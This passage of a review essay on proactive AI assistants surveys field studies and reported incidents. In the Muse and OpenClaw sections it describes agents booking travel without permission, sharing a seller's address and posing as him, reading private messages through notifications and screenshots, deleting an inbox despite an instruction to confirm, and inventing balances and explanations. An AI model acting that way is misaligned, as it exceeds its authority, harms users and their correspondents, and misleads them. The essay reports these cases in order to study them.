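The case for a fixed rule is that even people find these judgements hard. One participant said that engineers on the team couldn't always tell which information was for everyone and which was for their own group. A fixed rule may sometimes make the agent less helpful, but it is easier to trust than discretion nobody can check. The rule could still allow exceptions in which the person who shared a fact lets the agent use that one fact in the group and sees any resulting message before it goes out. This would suit the programme manager's ordinary work fairly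 well, but it would be too slow for an agent meant to respond during a discussion.

### The allow list and the person who never agreed

The agent sent direct messages only if a team opted in, and the team could use an allow list to choose who received them. One participant still objected to getting any, and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them.

An administrator may have put the participant on the list without telling them, or may have misunderstood the setting. The participant may also have agreed to a general description of the agent without realising that it included private messages, or may have agreed and forgotten. Qadri and colleagues use the case to show that a safeguard depends on how an administrator configures it and explains it to the team. This is probably right, but it is a convenient explanation for a team that includes the agent's developers, because it puts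 part of the responsibility on somebody else. Developers can design a setting that works even when an administrator is careless.

*Formal consent* means that somebody has completed the required procedure, such as signing a form or configuring a list, while *felt consent* means that the people affected believe they had a real say. The allow list could record formal consent without producing felt consent, because it let a team decide on behalf of its individual members. A collective decision is hard to avoid for messages to a whole channel, since everyone sees the same post. But a direct message reaches only one person, and her colleagues lose very little if she refuses it, so she could make that decision herself. The agent's first message could name whoever added her to the list, and the agent could send no more unless she agrees to them.

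Whether people felt they had consented to the agent also seemed to affect how they judged its mistakes. One participant, whose team had already tried AI in its report writing, compared the agent to a puppy, fun and full of potential but not yet to be trusted. A participant from another team that had embraced the project wasn't very frustrated by the agent's faults, because everyone was still learning. By contrast, someone who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" described it as the one who spoke most and was least invited. The deployment had a signed opt-in, but a signature doesn't show whether a person felt free to refuse or knew what the agent would do.

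Qadri and colleagues conclude that people tolerate fewer failures when they feel they have no control over an agent's boundaries. The interviews fit this conclusion, but they also fit the reverse, since people who came to dislike the agent might remember its arrival as more of an imposition than it seemed at the time. Teams that volunteer for experiments may also be more forgiving of any new tool. The study can't separate these possibilities because participants gave their accounts after weeks or months of use.

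Felt consent isn't enough by itself either, because it can rest on a misunderstanding, as it did for the friend who wanted Liv to react to her baby's photo. A company also can't audit a feeling the way it can audit a form. But it can ask each member privately after two weeks whether they still want the agent there. By then a new member will have seen what the agent does and will understand the question much better than on the first day, although an employee whose manager loves the agent may still not answer honestly.

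### Earning autonomy in steps

Several participants compared the agent to a new colleague who had started with too much freedom. One explained that a junior employee gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams had already limited the agent. One gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chat, where people could correct its mistakes, and another used it only in what a participant called a "walled garden".

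Qadri and colleagues propose making this the normal arrangement. A team would tightly restrict the agent's initiative at first and allow more as the agent proved competent. This reverses the order in existing frameworks, where, according to *From Tool to Agent* (2026), developers first decide how autonomous an agent is and the human role follows from that.

Two recent designs describe how such steps could work. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent starts by only observing. To reach each later level in a skill, it needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and it can never promote itself. If its work gets worse, the system demotes it automatically. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) defines four levels of trust, also set separately for each skill. The table applies these levels to Team Agent's comments on documents.

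| Level | What the agent may do | Document comments at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft an action but never carry it out | It writes comments that never appear in the document |
| Assist | Act after a person approves each draft | Someone discards the false errors before anyone gets a notification |
| Autonomous-sampled | Act alone while a person checks a sample | Comments appear at once, and someone reviews a few each week |
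| Full | Act freely, with a later audit | Comments appear at once, and the team may discover a bad batch afterwards |

Separate levels for each skill suit agents better than one general level. A new employee's good work on simple tasks is some evidence of good sense in general. But one participant observed that an agent may be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong, which is rare in people. With separate levels, Team Agent could have reached the highest level for finding bugs while staying at the lowest for mediating debates.

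Deciding when to promote an agent is harder. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves open how results should generally move a skill from one level to another. A team can count how many reported bugs were real when it assesses debugging, but it has no such count for joining a conversation. Colleagues who stop objecting may have grown to like the agent, or they may have started to ignore it, as one participant did after learning early on not to trust it. If an agent were promoted for a lack of complaints, it could gain more freedom in a channel because people had given up on it.

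It is also unclear whether trust accumulates in this way. In their student teams, Nixon and colleagues found no evidence that earlier impressions of the agent carried forward independently of its current behaviour. If the same is true at work, a month of good behaviour may not make people much more patient with an agent when it shares somebody's draft. The students, however, couldn't stop working with the agent, and the researchers revised it after the first session. Workplace agents also change whenever a company updates the underlying model, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. It would be prudent to move an agent down a level after a major update until the team has seen how it behaves.

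The first step also needs care, because an agent that silently reads everything may already be too much for people who dislike being watched. *The Digital Apprentice* gives the least autonomy to an agent that only observes, which makes sense if the danger lies in what the agent does. One of Team Agent's critics suggested a better starting point, where people first give the agent explicit instructions and let it take the initiative only when they trust how it carries them out. While it only follows instructions, it could read just the messages that mention it. But it would then learn less about the team before it began to volunteer help, and would probably make more mistakes when it did.

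One participant wondered whether an agent that always had the right answer could interrupt at any time. The agent's link to the poster was correct, but even a perfect record of finding documents would not have entitled it to share that link. *The Digital Apprentice* requires authorisation as well as evidence, but the problem of the allow list returns if a single administrator gives that authorisation. A team could extend the design's asymmetry between promotion and demotion to its own members. Everyone would have to agree before the agent gained a new power over the shared chat, and any member could withdraw the agent's permission to message them or use their drafts.

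## Field studies in shared documents and code editors

An assistant in a document or code editor has more ways to hold back than one in a chat. It can flag a possible problem to the writer alone, leave a comment, suggest new wording or edit the text itself. An edit may change somebody's work without interrupting anyone, while even a comment that leaves the text alone may interrupt everyone. Designers therefore have to choose the form of each intervention as well as its timing.

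### Suggestions after a commit

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the choice of moment among working programmers. They built ProAIDE, a feature that suggests improvements to code quality, into a code editor called Fleet. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own projects in May and early June 2025. ProAIDE offered a suggestion when a developer did one of three things:

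- asked the editor's AI for a change in terms too vague to act on
- declined an edit that the AI had proposed
- made a *commit*, which records a finished batch of changes in the project's history.

Each time, a small cue appeared. Clicking it opened a chat panel with a short explanation and some code that the developer could apply. Developers who had tried an earlier version found it intrusive when the panel opened by itself.

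ProAIDE made 229 suggestions. Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed a vague request. They opened 31 per cent of the 39 that followed a declined edit, and dismissed 62 per cent of them. Kuo and colleagues explain the difference with earlier research by Iqbal and Bailey, who found that mental workload falls between tasks. Somebody who has just committed code has attention to spare and is still thinking about its quality.

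Task boundaries probably do help, but this comparison can't isolate their effect, because ProAIDE made different offers at different moments. After a commit, it offered to review the finished work. After a developer declined an AI edit, it offered more AI help, which one developer compared to advertising. That offer might be unwelcome at any moment. There is also some evidence that content matters separately from timing. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers help to story writers when they stop typing. In a test with ten people, writers engaged much more with its suggestions when it chose them based on signs of what the writer was doing, such as generating ideas or revising.

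Developers also dealt with ProAIDE's unprompted suggestions faster than with help they had requested. On average, they took 45.4 seconds to accept or copy code after it appeared in 33 chat sessions that ProAIDE had started, and 101.4 seconds in 50 sessions they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues think this suggests that well-timed help fits better with what a developer is already thinking about, but they also give a simpler explanation. In the requested sessions, 42 per cent of the suggestions were example snippets, which developers had to adapt, compared with 15 per cent in the proactive sessions, where most suggestions were patches that the editor could apply directly. Developers may also have asked for help with harder problems, and a quick acceptance can mean that they barely read the code. The researchers used a significance test meant for matched pairs, although the sessions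 weren't matched, and drew 33 of the 50 requested sessions at random to equal the number of proactive ones.

Two-thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 per cent rated them reliable. Today's models would presumably make more reliable suggestions. Over the five days, the number of machines using ProAIDE fell from 18 to 8. The share of suggestions that people opened stayed steady, but those who disliked the feature may have stopped using it. The developers came from the research panel of JetBrains, which makes Fleet, and already used AI tools at least weekly.

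### Pauses in writing

A commit is a convenient signal because the developer makes it deliberately. Prose has no exact equivalent, so software has to infer the right moment from how the writer types and selects text. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested three such cues with 16 employees of a large software company, who wrote for a week in an editor with AI "partners" they had set up themselves. One partner might look for missing evidence and another might challenge the argument. A small tag could appear beside the text when the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some words. If the writer clicked the tag within 15 seconds, it showed a suggestion phrased as a question; otherwise it faded. The partner changed the text only if the writer then told it to.

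The writers ignored 58 per cent of the 1,100 tags, including 64 per cent of those after a pause, 56 per cent of those at the end of a sentence and 35 per cent of those after a selection. Selecting text is close to asking for help, so the more relevant comparison for uninvited help is between pauses and sentence endings, which differ only modestly. Someone who stops typing may be stuck or may be working out the next sentence, and the software detects the same pause either way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such events should prompt the system to assess whether the writer needs help, rather than to offer it automatically.

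Although they ignored most of the tags, the writers rated the timing 7.9 out of 10. In Horvitz's terms, a false alarm is almost harmless when it is only a small tag that fades, so the assistant can show one even when it is fairly unsure. But an important warning may fade along with the trivial ones. One participant also pointed out that questions about what she might have missed were no use if she had never heard of it. These writers had each chosen their own critics, which probably made them more patient than somebody whose co-author had added one.

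### Who may touch whose words

Co-writers were careful about changing each other's text long before AI assistants were added to shared documents. For *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing*, Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard (2019) interviewed 32 university researchers and students about academic texts they had co-written, and examined the revision histories of some of the documents. *Understanding and Supporting Collaborative Academic Writing as a Fragmented Process* (Larsen-Ledet, 2019) summarises the findings. The person who first writes a passage gains a "local expertise" in it that co-writers expect and respect. Some participants put their changes in comments to avoid directly altering another person's text and to let that person refuse.

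The software would generally have let these people edit any sentence, so an assistant that relies only on access rights will miss the convention, as Team Agent did when it linked to the unfinished poster.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) describes a shared editor in which AI agents wrote comments and never changed the text themselves. Any member of the group could insert or reject the wording an agent proposed. Anyone could also create an agent by describing its role and skills, and could give it tasks. For a week, 30 people in 14 groups, mostly from universities, used the editor for their own projects or for an essay about AI.

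The groups treated an agent's description as its creator's property. They created 39 agents and revised their descriptions 11 times, and only one of those revisions was made by someone other than the agent's creator. One participant said he had thought of his partner's agents as more or less his partner. Lehmann and colleagues connect this to local expertise, since the creator knows best what the agent is for.

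People used the agents' output much more freely. They accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to comments, and in 48 of these cases someone other than the commenter accepted the suggestion. This shows that co-writers felt entitled to use one another's agents. The counts don't record whose passage each suggestion changed, so it's unclear whether co-writers also felt entitled to let an agent reword one another's paragraphs.

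The editor also let agents start work by themselves, for instance at short intervals or once everyone had gone offline. Participants set up only 7 of their 67 tasks this way. One participant "hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there", even though the agents could only comment. Another liked coming back to a summary of what had happened so far.

Agents started 376 comments themselves while carrying out tasks. In the 13 groups with complete logs, people accepted only 16 suggestions from such comments, compared with 136 from replies. The difference probably has more to do with where the comments appeared than with whether the help was invited, because people had started most of these tasks by hand. A reply appeared where somebody was already looking, whereas a task could scatter comments across the document. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and participants found them wordy. A current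 model would write better comments, but somebody would still have to go through the document and deal with each one.

### Flags, comments, suggestions and edits

The table compares five forms of intervention in a shared document. A *silent flag* is a mark that only the writer of the passage can see, like a private version of the fading tag.

| Form | Who notices it | How people reverse it | Work it leaves |
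|---|---|---|---|
| Silent flag | The writer | They ignore it | A glance, and a correction if it is right |
| Comment | Everyone in the document, and often people who get notifications | They close it; the text hasn't changed | Reading it, deciding and rewriting |
| Suggested edit | Everyone who reads the passage | They reject it | Comparing two versions |
| Direct edit | Perhaps nobody | They restore the old text, if they notice the change | Finding the change and checking it |
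| New document | Anyone who gets the link or searches the folder | They delete it, unless someone has started relying on it | Working out whether it is official and who maintains it |

Direct edits can pass unnoticed, so designers who consider only interruptions will favour them. Unnoticed edits are also hard to reverse, because by the time somebody finds one, other sentences may depend on it.

Comments avoid this problem and suit an assistant that people don't yet know well. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) cites Birnholtz and Ibara's finding that co-authors who lack trust in each other often prefer commenting to editing directly, while trusted collaborators are more likely to make the edits themselves. In their own experiment, Lou and colleagues compared AI feedback in a chat window with AI comments attached to particular passages. With the comments, writers revised more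 precisely and felt more in control of the text, but found the work more demanding. These writers had asked for the feedback. An assistant that comments uninvited gives people work they didn't choose, as Team Agent did with its stray comments and unwanted documents.

A suggested edit takes less effort because somebody can accept it with one click, but this also makes it easy to accept carelessly. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor that highlighted the AI's changes and asked for confirmation before applying them. Participants found the highlighting useful, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends a clear step for accepting or rejecting AI text, and notes that accepted words look exactly like the writer's own. In a shared document, a colleague could accept a suggestion in a paragraph someone else is writing, and the writer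 might later mistake the new wording for her own. It seems sensible to let only the writer accept suggestions in a passage until she says it is ready.

When AI helps one writer privately, co-writers may want to know where it has changed their shared text. In *Show Me Your Prompts!*, Joshi and Yeh (2026) had eight pairs write short persuasive essays in an editor that showed each person varying amounts of their partner's AI use. One version showed the partner's prompt and the original text once the partner had accepted a change, and all 16 participants ranked it first or second. None of them ranked the version that showed no AI use in their top two, though Joshi and Yeh say this is what Google Docs and Overleaf offer.

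An assistant could still use silent flags, keeping each one private while the writer considers it and recording the AI's contribution only if she uses it. But people might feel differently about showing their prompts when the subject is personal. A prompt asking how to word a condolence letter may reveal far more about its writer than an essay on an assigned topic.

### A paragraph that Leila is still drafting

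Suppose Leila, Marek and Joy run a youth club and are writing its annual report. All three have agreed to let an assistant read the document and the club's records. Leila has typed "We worked with 340 young people this year. Losing Sam was hard on all of us, and" and stopped. Sam was a volunteer who died in the spring. The attendance sheet lists 304 young people.

The assistant might assume that Leila has swapped two digits and change the figure. But she may have included 36 teenagers who came only to the summer camp, and if she doesn't notice the edit, the report will leave them out. A suggested edit would leave her figure in place, but Marek could accept the edit before she could explain. A comment would alert Marek and Joy to an apparent mistake in a paragraph she hasn't reread.

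A silent flag is the best choice here. The assistant could use it to note that the attendance sheet has 304 and ask whether Leila's figure includes anyone else, since she is likely to know. It should wait until she moves on to another section, because she may have paused to think about Sam and the figure can wait ten minutes. The flag should stay until she deals with it, because a wrong figure matters more than a missed idea for the next sentence.

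The assistant should leave the sentence about Sam alone unless Leila asks for help. It could easily write a fluent ending, but it can't learn from the club's records what she wants to say about him.

A deadline changes what the assistant should do about the figure. If Leila is offline and Marek is about to send the report to a funder, the assistant should tell Marek privately that the two figures differ and that Leila hasn't confirmed hers, because sending the wrong one could embarrass the club. It still has no reason to edit the number without evidence of which figure is right.

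Marek might also ask the assistant to tidy the whole report, although Leila hasn't asked for any changes to her paragraph. The assistant could edit his sections directly and suggest changes to her paragraph that only she can accept. Once she has told the others to fix whatever they like, it can edit her paragraph directly too. When all three review the finished draft, an ordinary comment about the figure would be fine because they are all looking for mistakes.

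### Personal and unfinished writing

We can learn more from the field studies about Leila's figure than about her sentence on Sam. Like the programmers in *Need Help?*, ProAIDE's users each worked alone in the editor and could often test a suggestion by running the code. If they accepted a bad one, they could usually return to an earlier commit. People did share a document in the multi-user editor, but most of them were writing academic texts.

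The thought-partner study comes closest to private writing, since 19 of its 66 sessions were personal. But Zhang and colleagues had told participants to leave out confidential and highly sensitive information, and each participant wrote alone. All three deployments used volunteers and lasted no longer than about a week of use. The results are fairly good evidence of how people treat help they have chosen, with text they are willing to let researchers log, but much weaker evidence of how someone would react if a co-writer added an assistant to a document where she was trying to write about a death.

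Letting an assistant read a document is also more sensitive while the writing is unfinished, even if the assistant never intervenes. To decide whether to show a tag, the thought-partner system sent a language model the current draft and a log of the writer's keystrokes from the previous 15 seconds. The log can include words the writer typed and immediately deleted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the log may expose sensitive content and recommend that future systems process it on the writer's device or delete it quickly.

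Several of the people in Larsen-Ledet's summary occasionally copied text into a separate program so that they could work on it without their co-authors watching, which made it harder for the others to keep up. Joshi and Yeh describe an earlier experiment in which co-writers saw a sentence only once it was complete. Writers felt more comfortable, though their co-writers knew less about what they were doing. A designer could apply a similar delay to an assistant, so that it read a paragraph only after the writer had released it. The assistant then couldn't help Leila when she got stuck in the middle of a sentence unless she asked.

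## Private messages, email and the home

Outsiders can rarely see what an assistant does in a person's inbox, text messages or home, whereas co-authors can usually see what it has done to a shared document, and researchers can count its comments and edits. Most of the evidence from private settings comes from users who noticed something odd and told other people. Their accounts can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which probably include many that affected the people writing to the user.

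### Muse's unexpected messages

The best-documented cases involve Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than a typical chatbot. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by mid-November.

For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things they hadn't wanted Muse to do. One man was chatting with it about tides and fishing weather when it added "two bank updates", with exact balances at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were somebody else's. Other employees got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme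 privacy violation’*, adds that Muse reportedly booked one employee a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Muse also offered to message the seller of a coffee table for another employee, who said this was "not my conversation".

A woman who used Muse on her personal phone got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to find out how this could happen. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help disabled people operate a computer. An iPhone blocked the same requests. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so their tests show that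 it could, but not how often it does so unasked.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. But a colleague of the woman found that his Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Meta said in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) that users must opt in to notification access and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so the colleague's version may have had a different default. People could also grant the permission during setup without realising that notifications contain the text of their private messages. They would then have formally consented but still be astonished by the reminder.

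Meta also said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning that Muse had made them up, and that the company had already addressed them. A member of its Superintelligence team had told colleagues that the likely cause was Muse's built-in prompts to engage users between sessions. Muse seemed to respond by making things up, often about "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety". Ma treats the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Paul could not establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to other users. Meta runs each agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, which makes a leak between accounts less likely if the separation works. Meta could search other users' data for the same figures, which would provide better evidence than either side has offered publicly.

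We can't estimate a failure rate from the posts, since many came from a group where employees report problems. Still, Meta had some warning. Paul reported on launch day that people inside the company were worried about how the agent handled sensitive personal data. By late November, Montana's attorney general was leading an investigation by several states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

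### A keyboard sale and a deleted inbox

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises what a seller and a buyer on Facebook Marketplace told the Guardian. The seller, technology reviewer Matt Robb, had let Muse handle his listings. The buyer, Usman, asked about a keyboard, agreed on a price and received Robb's address. When he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter, he texted and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology for having "got tied up". Robb knew nothing about the messages or the visit.

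Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with potential buyers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that Muse may have acted on an authorisation it already had. A pickup address is meant for a buyer eventually, but most sellers give it out only once they have chosen a buyer and know they will be at home. Muse treated permission to use the address as permission to decide when to share it, much as Team Agent did with the unfinished poster.

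Another first-hand account comes from Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at Meta. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), she told an agent running on OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had her permission to use the inbox, and she had asked for the safeguard most people would suggest. But a model can fail to follow an instruction given in conversation. Software outside the model could have blocked the deletions until she pressed a button to approve them.

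In a third, less clear case, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, accused Muse of reading his private chats in Apple's Messages app. Meta denied that Muse had done so without consent. Aten, quoted in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026), said he had declined to connect Messages but later found the connection switched on. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Reece (2026) describes trying to read the Messages database from his own app. The Mac blocked him because he hadn't granted Full Disk Access, a permission that opens almost every file on the computer. Reece thinks Muse probably couldn't have read the messages without that permission, but he can't reconstruct what happened.

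Reece says Muse made up the explanation it gave Aten. Muse's later admission to Robb, "I never asked for consent", is equally weak evidence, because a language model can also make up a plausible confession. To investigate such cases, people need ordinary software to log what the agent opened and sent.

### What each failure calls for

These incidents involve four kinds of failure: the assistant speaks or acts when nobody wanted it to (*initiative*), reads something it shouldn't (*access*), says something false (*accuracy*), or gives information to the wrong person (*routing*).

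| Incident | Initiative | Access | Accuracy | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reminder | Unprompted message | Read an app the user hadn't knowingly connected | No known error | No known error |
| Bank balances | Unprompted message | Unknown | Failed if Muse invented them | Failed if they were another user's |
| Airbnb booking | Spent money without permission | No known error | No known error | No known error |
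| Keyboard sale | Arranged a pickup without asking | Seller supplied the address himself | Said he was at home | Gave a buyer the address too soon |
| Deleted inbox | Acted without confirming | Owner had connected the inbox | No known error | No known error |

A better model would invent fewer balances, but it could send the Signal reminder just as easily, perhaps with more persuasive wording. Stricter separation between accounts would prevent leaks but would not have stopped the Airbnb booking. Narrower permissions would have stopped the reminder but not the deletion of the inbox, because Yue wanted help with her email.

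Pushing an assistant to send unnecessary messages can also make it less accurate. If the Meta employee's explanation is right, Muse invented news because its instructions pushed it to say something when it had nothing to say. Horvitz's rule depends on the assistant being able to stay silent, but a prompt to engage people between sessions removes that option, so the assistant has to find a subject. Muse might be more accurate if Meta let it say nothing.

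### The correspondent who never agreed

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search its owner's text messages, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the owner has to approve this, but the other people in those conversations don't. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that if he installed the plugin, the people he texted would "never be notified".

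People who defend such tools can point out that recipients have always been able to share messages, and can now paste them into a chatbot. Walsh answers that taking a screenshot breaks one person's trust, whereas the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. This distinction isn't very persuasive by itself, since a betrayed friend may not care which of the two happened. A better argument is that somebody who forwards a message has read and chosen it, and can be held responsible. Software that searches ten years of texts for news of a friend's divorce can gather remarks from twenty conversations that nobody would have remembered or chosen to put together.

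The user's consent isn't enough because she can give it only for herself, just as Ruth couldn't consent for her father by clicking "allow." The same thread may describe the health of the user's sister, who told her about it in confidence.

A recipient's consent, without the sender's, seems sufficient for software that helps her read and answer her own messages. Spam filters process incoming email, and screen readers speak messages aloud to blind people. Hardly anyone thinks a sender should be able to switch these off, because they help the recipient receive what the sender wanted her to have. Her consent is a much weaker basis for building a lasting record of her friends, using their messages for an unrelated task, or telling somebody else what they said. A rule based on this distinction would allow less than most permission screens do, but people could still search their own texts.

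Usman didn't know he was writing to software, and he told the Guardian he thought he was speaking to Robb the whole time. If each message from Muse had carried a label saying so, he could have asked to hear from Robb himself before bringing his family to the building.

In an October 2026 notice to developers, Apple warned that Full Disk Access that reaches communication apps "can also compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with" (reproduced in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). Apple plans to require "very explicit user action" before an app gets this access. This may make users think harder, but their correspondents still won't know or have a say.

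### Whittaker's objection and the builders' reply

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has made the most prominent case against agents with access to a whole device. *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reported an early version of her argument. In June 2026 she argued that agents that need people's messages, calendars and credit cards amount to surveillance infrastructure, according to *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026).

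Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at each end can read a message. But the recipient's phone has to display the message in readable form, and an agent built into the phone's operating system can then capture the screen. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, writes that once captured, the data is outside Signal's control, which endangers everyone in the conversation. Signal can promise privacy only if the operating system doesn't expose messages, and three companies make the main consumer systems.

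Signal now blocks such captures by default on iPhones running iOS 27, and on Android where it can detect an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can't take screenshots unless they turn the protection off. Whittaker admits that the block is incomplete, since an agent might find the same data in the phone's files, and Signal can't yet offer it on Macs. She therefore asks operating-system companies to give developers an easy way to exclude their apps from AI access and to document properly how the agents work. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (Starks, 2026) reports that Apple, Google and Microsoft did not immediately respond, though Whittaker writes that Signal is in talks with some of the companies.

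The people who build agents have a serious reply. Users want help with their own messages, and an agent that can't see them can't help. Builders can reduce the danger in three ways:

- They can process messages on the device, so that no company receives them.
- They can ask for narrow permissions, such as one conversation for one task.
- They can let the agent draft messages but leave the sending to the user.

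OpenAI says its plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request calls for them, and keeps no index of them. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, told Sataua that calling it spyware was "a little too strong", because it is off by default and the user must grant access. He still saw significant risk in it.

OpenAI's limits address much of the complaint about unwanted initiative, since the plugin waits for a request. They do less to restrict access, because users must grant ChatGPT Full Disk Access and control over other apps to install the plugin. These permissions are broader than what OpenAI says the plugin does. In the Reuters tests, Muse bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps and used permissions left over from setup, which shows why broad permissions matter.

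Local processing protects privacy better when the model itself runs on the device. If only the plugin runs there, any messages the model needs for an answer must still be sent to a server. Some companies offer *confidential computing*, which processes data on a server in isolated hardware designed to prevent even the operator from reading it. Whittaker objects that this lets the provider decide how much privacy people get. Local processing has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the operating system can change what the agent does through an update.

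An assistant that drafted messages without sending them would have protected both Robb and Usman with very little inconvenience. It wouldn't satisfy the sister on Signal, whose objection, if she had one, would be to an assistant reading the messages. Whittaker's proposal would help her more, although it gives the choice to app developers rather than to the people in a conversation. A messaging app could go further by letting senders mark a thread as closed to assistants, and operating systems could enforce that choice. A determined recipient could still photograph the screen, but most exposure of this kind comes from people clicking through a setup page, and closing threads to assistants by default would protect against that.

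### Asking aloud at home

Research on how a home assistant should speak before acting long predates agents like Muse. For an experiment published in 2024, researchers fitted a rented studio flat with a smart speaker, television, lights, blinds and a robot vacuum cleaner. Six people each spent three hours there cooking, exercising or watching television. Six others played the assistant from a separate control room, where they watched through four cameras, typed what the speaker should say and operated the devices. The researchers then interviewed all twelve at length.

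Because people played the assistant, the study could examine communication without the technical limits of the time. The hidden operators made three kinds of unprompted remark, which explored what the resident was doing or wanted, suggested a service, or followed up on something the assistant had already done. The researchers concluded that software can't rely on guesses from context, because reactions differed between residents and a resident's wishes changed over time. They recommended conversations of more than one turn, in which residents can explain or revise what they want.

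Residents easily rejected or ignored suggestions that they still liked getting. Refusals are therefore as poor a guide to whether a suggestion is welcome as acceptances were in the PRISM tests. A designer who counted every refusal as a false alarm would make the assistant too quiet.

Earlier home studies mostly found that people preferred a middle level of initiative, in which the assistant makes a guess and asks permission before acting. Findings were less consistent on how it should start a conversation. In one study, most participants wanted it to ask whether they were available, but in another, most preferred it to give its message straight away. Expectations of help at home also differ between cultures.

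The flat had one resident at a time and wasn't anyone's home. In a real household, everyone in the room can hear a spoken question. An assistant that asks "Shall I remind you to take your antidepressant at nine?" in front of dinner guests reveals the prescription to them while asking for permission. Asking first protects the resident only if the question reveals nothing private. An assistant that has heard other voices should send such a question to the person's phone or wait until the guests have gone.

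### Scams, danger and self-harm

The strongest case for an assistant interrupting a private conversation is when someone is in danger and doesn't know it. Suppose George, a 78-year-old widower, gets messages from someone who claims to work for his bank and tells him to move his savings to a supposedly safe account. Nobody else in the conversation will warn him, so an assistant that stays silent to respect his privacy lets him lose his savings. The scammer never agreed to the assistant's presence, but that objection carries no weight because the scammer is trying to steal from George.

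People seem to accept interruptions of this kind. Studies of home assistants found no general agreement about which uninvited services people want, except in emergencies such as a fire or somebody fainting. But most of this research used storyboards, films or surveys, so it shows that people would welcome a correct warning but doesn't measure how often a working system would give one. The person who welcomes the warning also may not be the person being watched. In one study, a parent wanted parenting advice only when she asked for it, but wanted to know at once if her teenager drank beer, an alert the teenager might not have welcomed.

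The Muse incidents give a reason to worry about accuracy. Muse's invented messages tended to be about money, security and safety, where false alarms are most frightening and real warnings are most valuable. Someone who has received made-up updates about Bitcoin may well ignore a real warning about their savings.

Even a good detector will produce many false alarms, because most conversations are innocent. Suppose a detector reads 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are scams. If it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it produces about 109 warnings, of which about one in twelve is right. That accuracy might be acceptable for a private note advising George to ring the number on his bank card, since checking takes him five minutes. It would be far too low to justify freezing his account or telling his daughter that he has fallen for a fraud.

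Warnings about self-harm need the same distinction. If someone writes to a friend that she doesn't want to be alive, an assistant can privately offer her the number of a crisis line. A mistaken offer may embarrass her, but she can dismiss it. An alert to her mother or the police reveals what she wrote to people outside the conversation, and a mistaken one could do lasting harm. An alert might also teach her not to confide in her friend by message, which would cut off the help she was looking for. It is much easier to justify if she has named a person to contact in advance.

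None of these dangers justifies giving a general assistant access to everything. An assistant can identify a thief among George's correspondents only by reading their messages, so it would also read those from his sister, his doctor and his oldest friend. A scam check could avoid some of this reading by looking only at messages from unknown senders, or by starting only when George is about to pay somebody for the first time. It could run on his phone, keep nothing, and be allowed only to show him a warning.

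Software that checks George's messages for fraud should be separate from the assistant that plans his week. Otherwise he might grant access because he fears fraud, then find the same software reminding him to answer his sister. If an assistant learns of a serious danger while doing something he has already allowed, it should tell him. The chance of finding such a danger is a much weaker reason to let it read more.

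## How expectations differ between cultures

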